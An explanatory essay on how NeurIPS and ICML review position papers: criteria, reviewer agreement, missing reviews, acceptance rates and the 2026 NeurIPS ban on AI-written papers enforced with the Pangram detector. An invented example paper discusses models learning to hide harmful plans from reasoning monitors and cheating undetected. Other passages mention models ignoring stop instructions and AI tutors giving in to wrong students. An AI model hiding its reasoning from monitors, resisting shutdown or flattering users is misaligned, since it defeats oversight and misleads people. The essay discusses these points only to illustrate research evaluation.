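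Yang and colleagues also argue that reviewers can check a criticism of existing practice more easily than a call for a new direction. An experiment can test whether a benchmark is misleading, whereas deciding what the field should prioritise means guessing how research will develop over many years. They suggest this helps explain why 75% of the papers proposed changes to an existing practice and only 17% proposed a new direction. But the two groups had nearly identical average ratings, 6.24 and 6.29, so any effect is more likely to be on what people choose to write than on how reviewers score it.

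Evidence that would test a strategic argument about AI may also come too late. Suppose a paper's main premise is that companies will lose control of systems much more capable than today's unless they adopt a certain safeguard. Events could refute this only after somebody had built such systems without the safeguard, which would be a disaster if the premise is true. Authors can partly address this by naming earlier signs that would count for or against the premise, such as whether models ignore instructions to stop more often as they become more capable. Reviewers can then judge whether those signs would be good evidence.

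### What NeurIPS changed

In 2025 NeurIPS judged position papers by seven criteria, almost unchanged from that year's ICML criteria. For 2026 it replaced them with four. A paper should take a clear position, convince readers that its topic is of current interest, argue well, and invite discussion and refutation. Reviewers also consider novelty, rigour and significance, as in the other NeurIPS tracks.

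The 2026 criteria shift emphasis from discussion to argument, as the chairs promised. In 2025 reviewers had to predict whether a topic would inspire discussion. The 2026 criterion is mostly about whether the authors have considered how people who disagree might respond, which reviewers can see in the paper. The chairs also told authors to argue that their topic is interesting instead of assuming that everyone already agrees.

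The NeurIPS call also requires authors to ground claims about machine learning systems in appropriate technical research. A paper that relies on the claim that models deceive their users therefore needs experimental evidence, though it can cite other people's experiments. The call also warns that the urgency or importance of a position "does not justify a lack of rigorous argument in its favour". Safety researchers sometimes argue that even weak evidence should move people when the stakes are high enough. They can still make that argument, but they have to defend it like any other, and it won't excuse gaps elsewhere in the paper.

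ICML has moved slightly in the same direction. In its 2026 call, it asks for evidence and reasoning in support of "all claims", where the 2025 wording was just "claims". But its main test is still whether a position deserves more exposure. NeurIPS dropped that test from its 2026 call, although it now says the track aims for pluralism.

### Does rewarding discussion reward provocation?

The 2025 NeurIPS chairs chose papers partly to start public debate, but the easiest way to start a debate is to exaggerate. A paper titled "Benchmark Results Should Come With Error Bars" would be much more likely to be right than one titled "Benchmarks Are Worthless", but it would start less discussion because most people at the conference would already agree with it. Reviewers who had to predict only the amount of discussion would score the second paper higher, and authors who knew this would have a reason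 to write it. The rule that titles must state the position probably makes this worse, because a carefully qualified position makes a clumsy title.

There are good reasons to judge a position paper partly by the discussion it would prompt. ICML wants that discussion to be constructive and civil, so reviewers can mark down a paper that would only start a quarrel, and they score the support for its position separately. A position that nearly everyone accepts also gains little from publication, while debate can expose mistakes in a disputed one.

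Judging papers by their potential to prompt discussion also protects unpopular views, because it gives reviewers a reason to accept a paper they think is wrong. This matters in AI safety, where researchers disagree deeply about how likely the worst outcomes are.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the criterion favours provocation. Yang and colleagues' comparison of ratings doesn't answer this, because a paper can propose a new direction without being provocative, or be provocative about an old benchmark. The criterion seems to count for too much as one of five equally prominent marks, but it is probably worth keeping as a minor consideration for papers that reviewers already think are well argued.

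### Three tests from philosophy

Neither conference explains how to tell whether an argument is good. Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair, two philosophers who study everyday reasoning, proposed three tests in the 1970s that are simple enough for a reviewer to use. The tests are whether an argument's premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it.

Researchers who use computers to study argument quality apply the same tests. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) describes premises as acceptable if they are worthy of belief, relevant if they support or attack the conclusion, and sufficient if they are enough to draw the conclusion.

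Acceptability is a better standard than truth for the premises of a position paper, because reviewers often can't establish that a premise is true but can tell whether the paper gives a reasonable reader grounds to believe it. Reviewers can use the relevance test to catch evidence that sounds impressive but has no bearing on the conclusion. Arguments for a general rule most often fail the sufficiency test. The writer shows that a practice has a drawback and concludes that everyone should stop, without weighing the drawback against the benefits or considering a milder remedy.

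The three tests split ICML's single mark for support into separate questions, so a reviewer who uses them can tell the authors what kind of revision the argument needs. Reviewers still need judgement, because reasonable readers differ about which premises are acceptable.

### An invented example

An invented position paper called "Developers Should Not Train Models to Make Their Written Reasoning Look Safe" can serve as an example. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this text for signs that a model is about to do something harmful. Developers could also penalise a model during training whenever its reasoning contains such signs. The paper argues against such penalties because the model might learn to hide the signs and do the harmful thing anyway.

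The argument needs five premises:

1. Monitoring a model's written reasoning catches some harmful behaviour that monitoring its actions alone would miss.
2. Penalising unsafe-looking reasoning leads models to hide harmful plans, and does not simply lead them to give the plans up.
3. This will also be true of future models.
4. Developers can get most of the benefits of such training in other ways, for example by not showing the reasoning to users.
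5. Being able to catch harmful behaviour is worth more than the benefits that developers would lose.

The first four are factual, and the fifth is a value premise.

Testing premise 1 requires comparing a monitor that reads the reasoning with one that sees only the actions, on tasks where researchers already know which attempts were harmful. Testing premise 2 requires a training experiment. Researchers could train two copies of a model on tasks where cheating is possible and they can detect it independently, penalising suspicious reasoning in only one copy. They would then compare how often each copy cheats and how often a monitor notices from the reasoning. If the penalised copy cheated much less and the monitor still caught the remaining cheating, premise 2 would be false for that model.

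No experiment on current models can establish premise 3. Tests on models of several sizes could show whether hiding becomes more common as models improve, but premise 3 would still be an extrapolation from the results. Premise 4 needs both an explanation of why developers might want this training and evidence that the substitutes work.

For premise 5, the paper can only give reasons. It might draw a comparison with aviation, where some regulators let pilots report certain mistakes without punishment because they would rather know about them.

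Suppose the paper cites two good studies for premise 1 and a single experiment on one model for premise 2. It assumes premise 3, gives a paragraph of reasoning for premise 4 and states premise 5 openly. It replies to developers who worry that users might see dangerous information in the reasoning. It asks developers not to reward or penalise the reasoning in training, and to disclose whether they did. The authors also promise to withdraw their recommendation if experiments on other models find no hiding.

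By Johnson and Blair's tests, premises 1 and 5 are acceptable, premise 4 is plausible but has little support, and premise 2 is acceptable for one model. Premise 3 needs a supporting argument to be acceptable.

The paper also has a problem with relevance. Suppose it cites experiments in which models' written reasoning omitted something that had influenced their answers, even though nobody had trained the reasoning to look safe. These results count against premise 1, even though they seem to support it. The less reliable the reasoning is to begin with, the less developers lose by making it worse.

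As for sufficiency, the premises better support a warning, or a pause until more evidence arrives, than a permanent rule for every developer.

The table gives one defensible set of results. The NeurIPS call doesn't attach numbers to its criteria, so the table only shows whether the paper meets them.

| Criterion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ICML: position | Yes | The title states it, and some developers would disagree |
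| ICML: support | 2 (fair) | One experiment and nothing about future models, for a rule without exceptions |
| ICML: significance | 4 (excellent) | If the authors are right, developers could lose a way of catching harmful behaviour |
| ICML: discussion potential | 4 (excellent) | Developers can act on it and have reasons to resist |
| ICML: alternative views | Yes | Answers one serious objection, but not the view that written reasoning is too unreliable to protect |
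| ICML: call to action | No mark on the form | Names who should act and two things they should do |
| ICML: communication quality | 3 (good) | Clear, but doesn't define "look safe" |
| ICML: context | 3 (good) | Covers the main work but misreads one group of experiments |
| NeurIPS: clear position | Met | Fits in one sentence |
| NeurIPS: topic of current interest | Met | Explains why developers face this choice now |
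| NeurIPS: well argued | Not met | Same weaknesses as under support |
| NeurIPS: invites discussion and refutation | Met | States what would change the authors' minds |

At ICML, a reviewer could reasonably give the paper a 4, a borderline accept, based on these marks, because its importance and potential for discussion make up for its weak support. A NeurIPS reviewer would have a stronger case for rejection, because the weak support falls under the criterion that the chairs now emphasise, and their warning about importance and rigour applies to this paper.

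Adding "Yet" to the title could improve the paper. "Developers Should Not Yet Train Models to Make Their Written Reasoning Look Safe" would no longer need premise 3, and for premise 2 it would only have to show a serious risk. The mark for support could rise to 3, but the new title is less striking, so the mark for discussion might fall to 3.

### How often reviewers agree

Another competent reviewer could give the original version a 3 for support, reasoning that one good experiment is enough to justify caution. No published study seems to measure how often reviewers of position papers agree. The available evidence, which covers conference papers in general and much shorter arguments, is not very reassuring.

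In 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently judge the same sample of submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced more disagreement, but on 24 papers both committees were unanimous and reached opposite decisions. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and finds that when one reviewer scored one paper above another, a different reviewer preferred the same paper 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

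People who rate short arguments can agree even less. For *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), ten crowd workers per argument said whether they would recommend that a friend use it in a speech, regardless of their own opinion. ICML asks its reviewers to do something close to this. Average agreement was 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) notes that the researchers attributed the low agreement to the subjectivity of the task.

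More detailed criteria and more careful raters may help. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) describes a collection of arguments rated on 15 aspects of quality, including Johnson and Blair's three tests. The raters' agreement was 0.51 for overall quality and at least 0.26 for every aspect. The two studies can only be compared roughly because they used different arguments and different measures of agreement.

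Reviewers of position papers probably agree less often than main track reviewers, who can settle some disputes by checking a proof. This is a guess, and it could be wrong because position papers give reviewers far more material to judge than a few sentences from a debate, and main track reviewers also disagree about what is important.

A conference could measure how consistently reviewers judge position papers by repeating the 2021 NeurIPS consistency experiment with them. The reviews that ICML publishes would be a poor substitute, because they exclude rejected papers unless their authors choose to release them, and so omit many of the most negative reviews. But the experiment would need twice as many reviews for each paper in the sample, and NeurIPS already struggled to find enough reviewers for its first position track.

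For now, small differences in average scores deserve little weight. The same score may mean different things in different subjects, as *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) argues for machine learning in general, and a position track covers subjects as different as copyright and causal inference. ICML tells its area chairs to base their recommendations on the content of the reviews, not just the average scores.

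## Reviewers, author replies and acceptance decisions

NeurIPS first ran a position paper track in 2025. Under its published schedule, papers that the chairs let through to review would go to area chairs on 2 July and to reviewers a day later. Reviewers would have about five weeks before they and the area chairs began discussing the papers on 8 August. In the week of 10 August, authors could comment on the reviews in a survey. Area chairs would write meta-reviews, which weigh up the reviews and recommend a decision, by 28 August, and authors would learn the outcome on 18 September.

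The track couldn't keep to this schedule because too many reviewers never delivered their reviews. By design, the schedule also gave authors no chance to reply directly to their reviewers, which proved unpopular.

### Missing reviews and late decisions

NeurIPS disclosed the following March that around 35% of the track's reviewers were unresponsive. The chairs wanted at least three reviews for every paper, which is hard to achieve at that rate. If each reviewer independently has a 35% chance of dropping out, only 27% of papers assigned three reviewers get all three reviews (0.65³). With five reviewers, 76% of papers get at least three reviews, and with six, about 88% do.

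The 496 papers that the chairs eventually considered needed 1,488 reviews in total. If 35% of those reviews had gone missing, the chairs would have had to replace about 520. These figures are only illustrative, since NeurIPS hasn't said how many reviewers it first assigned to each paper.

NeurIPS had too few reviewers for the track and turned to emergency reviewers, who agree to review a paper at short notice. It put the shortage down partly to the format, which was new to the conference and left reviewers unsure what they were expected to do. More reviewers than planned also failed to finish their work or stopped answering. It's hard to tell how much the format mattered, because NeurIPS gave no comparable figure for the main track.

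Hurried reviews are probably a bigger problem for position papers than for most other papers. A reviewer who knows the field can often quickly spot a missing comparison in a table of results, but may need several days to realise that a paper doesn't address the strongest objection to its argument.

The search for replacements delayed decisions past 18 September, so they overlapped with other conferences' schedules. Anticipating this, the chairs emailed authors to suggest that they prepare to submit elsewhere. This was considerate but of limited use, because conferences generally refuse papers that are still under review at another one. Authors could either withdraw from NeurIPS or wait and risk missing the next deadline. The organisers later acknowledged with regret that some had missed it.

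These authors could still submit to ICML's position track, but its deadline was not until 28 January 2026. A four-month delay can make a paper about a proposed law useless if parliament votes on it before Christmas, though the same delay does little harm to a theorem.

The NeurIPS tracks planned to share a pool of reviewers in 2026, which should also ease the shortage by stopping the conference from giving the same person a full load of reviews in two tracks at once. The pool could be very large, since the main track alone had 20,518 reviewers in 2025, nearly one for every submission, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The 2025 position track chairs also advised their successors to recruit more reviewers than they needed and assign more of them to each paper.

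The other remedy was to penalize late or negligent reviewers. In 2025 the main track's chairs could already withhold reviews from authors who had not finished their own reviewing on time. They could also reject the papers of grossly negligent reviewers, and they reversed decisions in 11 such cases. The position track joined this scheme in 2026, and the penalties now apply across tracks. Someone who is late with a review of a position paper can expect to wait for the reviews of their own main track paper, which leaves them less time to reply.

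The penalty should work on machine learning researchers, many of whom submit to NeurIPS every year. It can't work on reviewers who have no paper there, such as a lawyer or philosopher recruited to assess an argument about regulation. A position track needs such reviewers more than the main track does. The penalty also doesn't stop reviewers from submitting careless reviews on time. NeurIPS doesn't seem to have reported yet how many position track reviewers were unresponsive in 2026.

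### Why authors could not reply

Unlike ICML, NeurIPS did not have author responses in its position paper track. Before the reviews were in, its organisers argued that rebuttals are mostly about experiments, which reviewers of position papers don't evaluate. They wanted authors and critics to discuss the ideas in public instead, on OpenReview or wherever the authors liked. They were still working on places for that discussion when they announced the change.

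One of several problems with this reasoning is that many position papers contain experiments. One paper on ICML's list of 2026 position papers, by Nikita Marshalkin, argues that software for estimating people's ages from photographs does not process biometric data, a question with legal consequences in Europe and the United States. Marshalkin tested 14 models on three face verification benchmarks and found that the age estimators fell far short of being able to identify anyone. Another paper on the list, by Enkelejda Kasneci and Gjergji Kasneci, is about AI tutors that give in to students who are wrong. It introduces a benchmark in which students put pressure on the tutor, for example by insisting that their notes say they are right. Reviewers could misread either set-up as easily as an experiment in the main track.

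Reviewers can also misunderstand an argument that has no experiments. Suppose a reviewer of the paper on outside testing objects that companies would have to hand over their models, when the paper proposes only that testers work on the company's premises under supervision. The authors could clear this up in one sentence. If they aren't allowed to reply, the reviewer may mark down the paper's support, significance and treatment of opposing views because of a proposal that isn't in it. Arguments are, if anything, easier to misread than experiments, so author replies may be more necessary for position papers than for other papers.

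A reply also lets authors offer to change the paper. The hypothetical paper in the previous section, about training models to make their reasoning look safe, would have been easier to defend with "Yet" in its title. In a normal discussion period, the authors could propose adding the word, and a reviewer could say whether that would answer her objection. At NeurIPS in 2025, the authors could describe such a change in the survey, and the area chair could consider it, but they couldn't discuss it with the reviewer.

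Public discussion is worth encouraging, since it may improve an idea or bring it to more people. But it does little to help authors whose paper is about to be rejected because a reviewer misread it.

When the decisions came out, NeurIPS gave another reason. The chairs had hoped for more civil exchanges, and said that a growing body of research showed that rebuttals can be biased and expose reviewers to "peer review bullying", but did not name the studies. The main track offers some support for the worry. In 2025, NeurIPS noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a long exchange with authors, then stayed silent or critical in private discussions with the area chair.

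This is a better reason than the one about experiments, since persistent authors can wear down a reviewer of any kind of paper. The problem might be even worse in a position track, where people care about the conclusions and reviewers can't point to a failed experiment to end the dispute. But the conference could have limited it by allowing each author a single short reply. Authors could then have corrected misreadings and offered changes, but couldn't have kept arguing until the reviewer gave up.

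The chairs also mentioned the track's tight timeline. They had set aside almost three weeks in August for reviewers and area chairs to confer, which could have included a week for author replies. But a third of the reviewers were missing, so many authors would have been replying to absent reviewers.

### The survey and the complaints

The survey and a process called adjudication replaced the author response. Authors could use the survey to comment on the quality of their reviews and say how they would revise the paper. They could use adjudication to privately report a reviewer for possible misconduct.

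NeurIPS said adjudication was meant to deal with reviewers' behaviour, not to change scores afterwards. But area chairs and programme chairs could see everything authors had submitted, including complaints, and could use it in their decisions, so a complaint could still affect a paper's chances.

Authors therefore had to guess how to use the system. According to the chairs, some followed earlier conferences' advice on improving a paper's chances, while other authors and reviewers took the new rules at face value. The chairs presented this as a communication problem. It was also a fairness problem, because the chairs read the survey responses carefully, and an author who in effect wrote a rebuttal may have gained an advantage over one who only answered the questions.

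Misconduct is also hard to distinguish from bad judgement in a position track. A reviewer clearly misbehaves by insulting the authors, but not by finding the evidence for a premise too thin. A harder case is a reviewer who gives the paper on outside testing the lowest possible mark and writes only that regulation always fails. She may be biased, or she may sincerely think that the paper ignores the main objection and have explained this badly. In a normal process the authors could ask her, but in 2025 they could only report her or do nothing.

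This may be partly why NeurIPS later described adjudication as "noisy". The chairs also said it had been instrumental in identifying some cases of misconduct, and several investigations were still under way when they announced the decisions. They did not publish how many complaints they received or upheld. Such a private channel seems worth keeping alongside author responses, since authors may be reluctant to accuse a reviewer of misconduct in a discussion the reviewer can read.

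The chairs reported that authors objected mainly to being unable to discuss possible changes with their reviewers. The chairs accepted this objection, and in March 2026 they announced that authors and reviewers would have a discussion period, as in the main track. This should resolve most misreadings, but the position track will also have the main track's problem of reviewers raising their scores to avoid further argument.

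Even with a discussion period, authors can't answer everything. In the 2025 main track, after authors had replied, area chairs sometimes raised a serious problem that no reviewer had noticed. Some of these papers were rejected despite high ratings. When authors asked why they couldn't respond, the organisers said that giving everyone a fair chance to do so would have added weeks to the schedule.

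### How many papers get in

NeurIPS accepted 40 position papers in 2025. That is 8% of the 496 left after desk rejections and withdrawals, or 6% of the 657 originally submitted, a total that Engelhardt and Gorman reported before review began. The main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, or 24.5%. NeurIPS doesn't explain which submissions it excluded as invalid, so the two tracks' rates aren't perfectly comparable, but the position track's rate is much lower whichever total is used.

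ICML's figures are less complete. Its fact sheets list 75 accepted position papers for 2024 (ICML (2024)) and 73 for 2025 (ICML (2025)), but not the number of submissions. If ICML kept its promise of roughly equal acceptance rates in both tracks in 2024, it received about 270 position paper submissions, well under half the number NeurIPS received in the first year of its track. ICML (2026) doesn't report the number of position papers.

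The forum thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* (2025) quotes the conference's decision email for the 2025 main track totals and also gives totals for 2024. Paper Copilot, a site that tracks conference statistics, lists the same 2025 figures in its *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*.

| Conference | Position papers submitted | Position papers accepted | Main track submissions | Main track papers accepted |
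|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | No published total | 75 | 9,473 | 2,610 (27.5%) |
| ICML 2025 | No published total | 73 | 12,107, without desk rejections | 3,260 (26.9%) |
| ICML 2026 | No published total | No published total | 24,661 | 6,552 (26.6%) |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 657 at first; 496 after desk rejections and withdrawals | 40 (6% of 657; 8% of 496) | 21,575 valid submissions | 5,290 (24.5%) |
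| NeurIPS 2026 | 969 at first | No published total | No published total | No published total |

In 2025, ICML accepted one position paper for every 45 main track papers, and NeurIPS accepted one for every 132. ICML accepted about as many position papers in 2025 as in 2024, although submissions to its main track grew by 28%.

NeurIPS received 969 position papers in 2026, 47% more than in 2025. The chairs rejected 178 of them because of AI-written text, leaving at most 791 for an ordinary acceptance decision.

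### The dispute over accepting so few

The NeurIPS chairs planned to accept only a small number of position papers because they thought promoting a few well would start more public discussion than publishing many that nobody would notice. They wanted to give each accepted author more attention than a conference normally can, including new presentation formats and individual advice on communicating the work. Staff and volunteers could only do this for a limited number of authors.

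This has some merit. Most papers get very little attention at a conference with more than 5,000 papers, and an argument about what the field should do is wasted if researchers never hear it. An author with a good idea about AI policy may also have no experience explaining it to journalists or officials.

But NeurIPS could have promoted some position papers without rejecting others. Main tracks already decide separately which papers to accept and which to promote. ICML accepted 3,260 main track papers in 2025, picked out only 313 as "spotlight posters", and chose a smaller number for talks. NeurIPS could have accepted 120 position papers, given special help to 40, and given the rest a poster and a place in the proceedings. This would have taken more space and organisation, but space doesn't seem to have been scarce. That year the main track's chairs accepted comfortably fewer papers than the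 venue could hold, and said that space had played a negligible role in their decisions.

The low rate also made the decisions depend more on the chairs' preferences. NeurIPS told authors whose high-scoring papers were rejected that they were "in good company". Reviewers had evidently approved of more papers than the chairs could accept, so the chairs had to choose among them on other grounds, including whether a paper would suit a broad discussion. Because reviewers often disagree, luck must also have played a large part, so a rejection from this track is weak evidence that a paper was bad.

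Critics complained that the small number of places made the track exclusive and limited the diversity of views. The chairs stood by their decision for that year and replied that the accepted papers touched on many of the topics the community had raised. This doesn't fully answer the complaint, because 40 papers could cover 40 topics and offer only one view on each. On a question such as whether governments should limit the training of more powerful AI models, readers need a good case for limits, a good case against them, and probably a few positions that reject how the question is framed. Chairs with 40 places for all of machine learning will find it hard to give four of them to one question.

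ICML's 2026 list includes specialised papers that a small track for a general audience would probably leave out. One is about whether image recognition systems rely too much on texture, and another uses Sudoku to argue that neural networks need help from symbolic methods when a solution has to be correct.

Nobody has shown that the 2025 selection was narrow. That would require comparing the positions in accepted and rejected papers, and many rejected papers are not public. The critics' argument about the likely effect of a low acceptance rate is still fairly convincing.

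The chairs concluded that future tracks should have the resources to aim for a higher acceptance rate. Their successors said they wanted more consistent standards and acceptance rates across the NeurIPS tracks. At the main track's 2025 rate, they would accept about 190 of the 791 papers left after the rejections for AI-written text, and the conference could hardly coach that many authors individually.

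## The NeurIPS 2026 rule against AI-written position papers

The NeurIPS 2026 call for position papers required the text to be "substantially written by human authors", with AI used only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. Authors could still use AI in the research behind a paper. They had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. Reviewers had to promise not to write their reviews with AI.

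In early June the track's chairs, Alex Lu, Seth Lazar and David Rugamer, announced that many authors seemed to have broken the rule. Relying mainly on an AI detector, they rejected 178 of the 969 submissions before review and demanded proof that another 123 were their authors' own work.

### Why the rule is stricter for arguments

The rules for other kinds of paper are less strict. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) describes how much conferences' policies differ. In the NeurIPS main track, authors don't have to report AI editing, and they need to describe AI tools only if these are an important, original or non-standard part of the method. ICML lets authors use AI to help with writing, and ICLR asks them to declare any use.

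The position track chairs thought that letting AI write an argument does little for the research community and creates two problems. Generated text is often slick but can stray from what its authors meant, and if they don't check it before submitting, reviewers have to. If the text is good, nobody can tell who deserves the credit. NeurIPS accepts that careful authors could verify every line and use AI only to rephrase their own ideas, but readers can't tell these authors from careless ones. The chairs also thought too many submissions looked non-compliant for them to trust authors' assurances.

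The point about checking is stronger for position papers than for most others. A reviewer can judge the results of an experimental paper even if its introduction is vague, but a position paper often has little besides its text. When a reviewer finds a gap in an argument that a person wrote, she can usually assume the author had something in mind and try to work out what it was. A generated argument may have no such idea behind it, and she could spend an hour finding that out.

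The rule does less to settle who deserves credit. Someone could ask a model for a thesis, three objections and replies to them, write it all up by hand, and comply, while someone who gave a model ten pages of notes on an original thesis to turn into a paper would break the rule. Writing by hand does at least force an author to go through each step of the argument, which is some of the checking that reviewers would otherwise have to do.

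There is good evidence that the chairs were right not to rely on declarations. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment in which ICML randomly assigned some of its reviewers to a policy that banned language models or to one that allowed limited help. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway. Authors have more to gain from breaking such a rule than reviewers do. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad* (2026), the journal editor Kevin Munger describes three recent requests to review papers that he judged to be largely AI-generated. All three journals required authors to disclose AI use, and in each case the disclosure was missing or incomplete.

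These findings are also a problem for the track's rule about reviewers, which depends on a promise much like the one many ICML reviewers broke.

### How the detector works

The chairs used Pangram, a commercial detector. It splits a paper into windows, normally of 250 to 350 words, and estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text. It flags windows with a probability above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged, so a paper with 18 of its 20 windows flagged scores 90%.

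A score of 100% means that AI played a substantial part in many places in the paper. The score is not the probability that AI wrote the paper. It also doesn't measure the share of words that AI wrote, because Pangram can flag a window in which a person wrote many of the sentences.

On the first run, 273 submissions (28.2%) scored 100%. The chairs found this surprisingly high, since audits of Pangram had reported that it wrongly flags less than 0.1% of human text. They therefore ran it on papers from other venues and years, including the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets and the FAccT conference, whose 2022 papers were written before ChatGPT came out.

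| Papers | Number tested | Score of 50% or more | Score of 90% or more | Score of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position track 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position track 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

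The comparison with FAccT is a little unfair, because its papers had already passed review and the NeurIPS papers had not. The two NeurIPS tracks are a better match, and in 2026, position papers were more than four times as likely as dataset papers to score 90% or more. A likely reason is that anyone can generate an entire position paper in an afternoon, whereas a dataset paper also needs a dataset. AI writing also became much more common in both tracks within a year.

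### Smaller windows and tests on edited text

Long windows could be unfair to authors who had used AI for only a few scattered sentences, so the chairs tried windows of about 100 and 50 words. To see how much AI writing each size would miss, they had ChatGPT generate ten position papers. With the default windows, all ten scored 100%. With 100-word windows, all ten scored at least 70% and seven scored at least 90%. With 50-word windows, only three reached 70% and none reached 90%.

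The chairs chose the 100-word windows, which reduced the share of 2026 submissions scoring 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%. They knew this would let some offenders through. A 90% cut-off would have missed three of the ten papers that ChatGPT wrote entirely.

The chairs also needed to know whether Pangram would flag editing that the rule allowed. They took a random 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT 2022 papers and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 process them in various ways. Proofreading and light copy-editing were clearly permissible. The chairs considered heavy copy-editing, reorganising paragraphs, alternating revisions by a person and a model, and translation borderline. Changing the argument, writing a passage from a one-sentence plan, and generating text for a person to touch up were clear violations.

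According to NeurIPS, Pangram flagged the clear violations and none of the permissible uses, even when the editing changed the wording a lot. In a further test, the chairs cut off the ends of passages and GPT-5.5 completed them. Pangram never flagged a passage in which the model wrote 20% or less of the text.

### The thresholds and the results

The chairs combined the scores with other evidence, such as what authors had declared and what else they had submitted.

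| Pangram score | Further ground | Result | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | Rejection | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one scoring this high, or had another desk-rejected paper | Rejection | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or declared nothing | Rejection | 22 |
| 80% to just under 90% | None | Rejection unless the authors prove human work | 123 |

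The 123 papers in the last row are 12.7% of submissions. A different group, the submissions that scored 90% or more with 100-word windows, coincidentally also makes up 12.7%. That group should contain about 123 papers too, but the chairs list only 77 in the first row. They may have counted the rest in the second row because those papers also met its conditions, but they don't explain the difference.

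The chairs enforced the rule less strictly than it was written. In about 605 papers, or 62.3% of submissions, at least half of the 100-word windows were flagged as AI-written, but the chairs acted against only 301. The other 300 or so presumably declared some AI use, and they went ahead. AI very likely did more than copy-edit some of them.

Authors had until 15 June to supply evidence for the 123 papers. The chairs asked for an online version of each paper with its edit history, marked at three points: before the authors used AI, just after the largest AI edits, and at submission. Authors also had to show that AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its edits. The chairs said they might accept equivalent evidence. The June newsletter from NeurIPS (2026) repeats the numbers but doesn't give the results of the appeals, and the conference doesn't seem to have published them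 since. If every appeal failed, at most 668 papers were left for review.

### Is the evidence good enough?

Even if a detector makes no mistakes on ten edited passages, its true error rate on such passages could be as high as 26%, at a 95% confidence level. The chairs acknowledged that the sample was small. Their thresholds give some extra protection, since rejection normally requires 80% or more of a paper to be flagged, so one wrongly flagged passage isn't enough. But errors within a paper are unlikely to be independent. If an author's style, or the way she uses AI to polish her English, causes Pangram to flag one passage wrongly, it may well flag most of the others.

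The FAccT 2022 papers are better evidence. None of the 159 scored 50% or higher, which puts the error rate for whole papers below about 1.9% at the same confidence level. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), an outside audit, compared four detectors on a large collection of human and generated text and found that Pangram rarely flagged human text or missed generated text. It was the only detector to keep false accusations to 0.5% or less while still reliably catching AI text.

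So the chairs probably didn't reject many papers by people who had used no AI. The evidence is much weaker for people who had used it within the rules. Nobody polished a paper with ChatGPT in early 2022, so the FAccT papers of that year can't show how Pangram scores permitted editing. The chairs had little evidence on that beyond the ten passages. They could have asked a hundred researchers to edit their own old papers with AI under the rule, then run Pangram on the results.

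Even an accurate detector can flag more compliant papers than violations if few papers break the rule. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia imagine a conference that receives 20,000 submissions and uses a detector that catches 80% of violations but wrongly flags 1% of compliant papers. If 1% of submissions break the rule, the detector flags 160 violations and 198 compliant papers. If 5% do, it flags 800 violations and 190 compliant papers.

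This matters less for the position track, where violations were evidently common. Suppose a quarter of the 969 papers broke the rule, and the chairs' thresholds flagged 70% of those and 1% of the rest. The chairs would have rejected about 170 papers rightly and 7 wrongly. That is a good ratio, but seven groups of authors would have lost their place in the conference for something they didn't do.

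Pangram is also a closed commercial product, so authors can't examine why it flagged them. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia complain that a bare score gives an accused person no specific claim to rebut. Pangram's results can also depend on how the text is divided. The essayist Freddie deBoer, who says he never uses AI to write, reports testing one of his essays after a reader accused him of using it (*I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, 2026). Pangram rated a section of about 300 words as 100% AI-written, but rated the whole 5,000-word essay, including that section, as 100% human. When he broke the section into pieces, Pangram rated those as human too.

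The chairs respond to such doubts by saying that they tested the detector themselves and chose cautious settings. This is a fair reply to deBoer's example, because one bad section would hardly affect a whole paper's score. But it doesn't help an author who wants to know what was wrong with her paper.

### Denials and appeals

Twenty-two papers declared no AI use and scored at least 50%, which was enough for rejection. Without that declaration, the threshold was 80%. Authors who had used no AI would naturally declare so, and they therefore faced a stricter test than authors who admitted using it.

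This makes some sense because text written without AI should score close to zero, as the FAccT 2022 papers suggest. A score of 50% is therefore much stronger evidence against a denial of AI use than against an admission of light editing. The rule also rewards honest declarations, which the chairs need. But the group includes authors who declared nothing, and some of them may have skipped a question on the form.

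All 178 rejections were final "under standard circumstances", so the authors with the most at stake had no ordinary way to object. The chairs argued that extensive AI use, even when responsible, can be indistinguishable from misuse, and that the community shouldn't have to work out which is which. This is a reasonable view of who should carry the burden of proof, but it doesn't explain why an author who scored 88% could try to meet that burden when an author who scored 92%, and had saved every draft, couldn't. Opening the same appeal to everyone would have added at most 178 files to read, and probably far fewer, since most people who had generated their papers would have had no drafts to send.

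The second row of the table is also harsh because one co-author's rejected submission could put a different paper in that row, even if the other co-authors didn't know about it.

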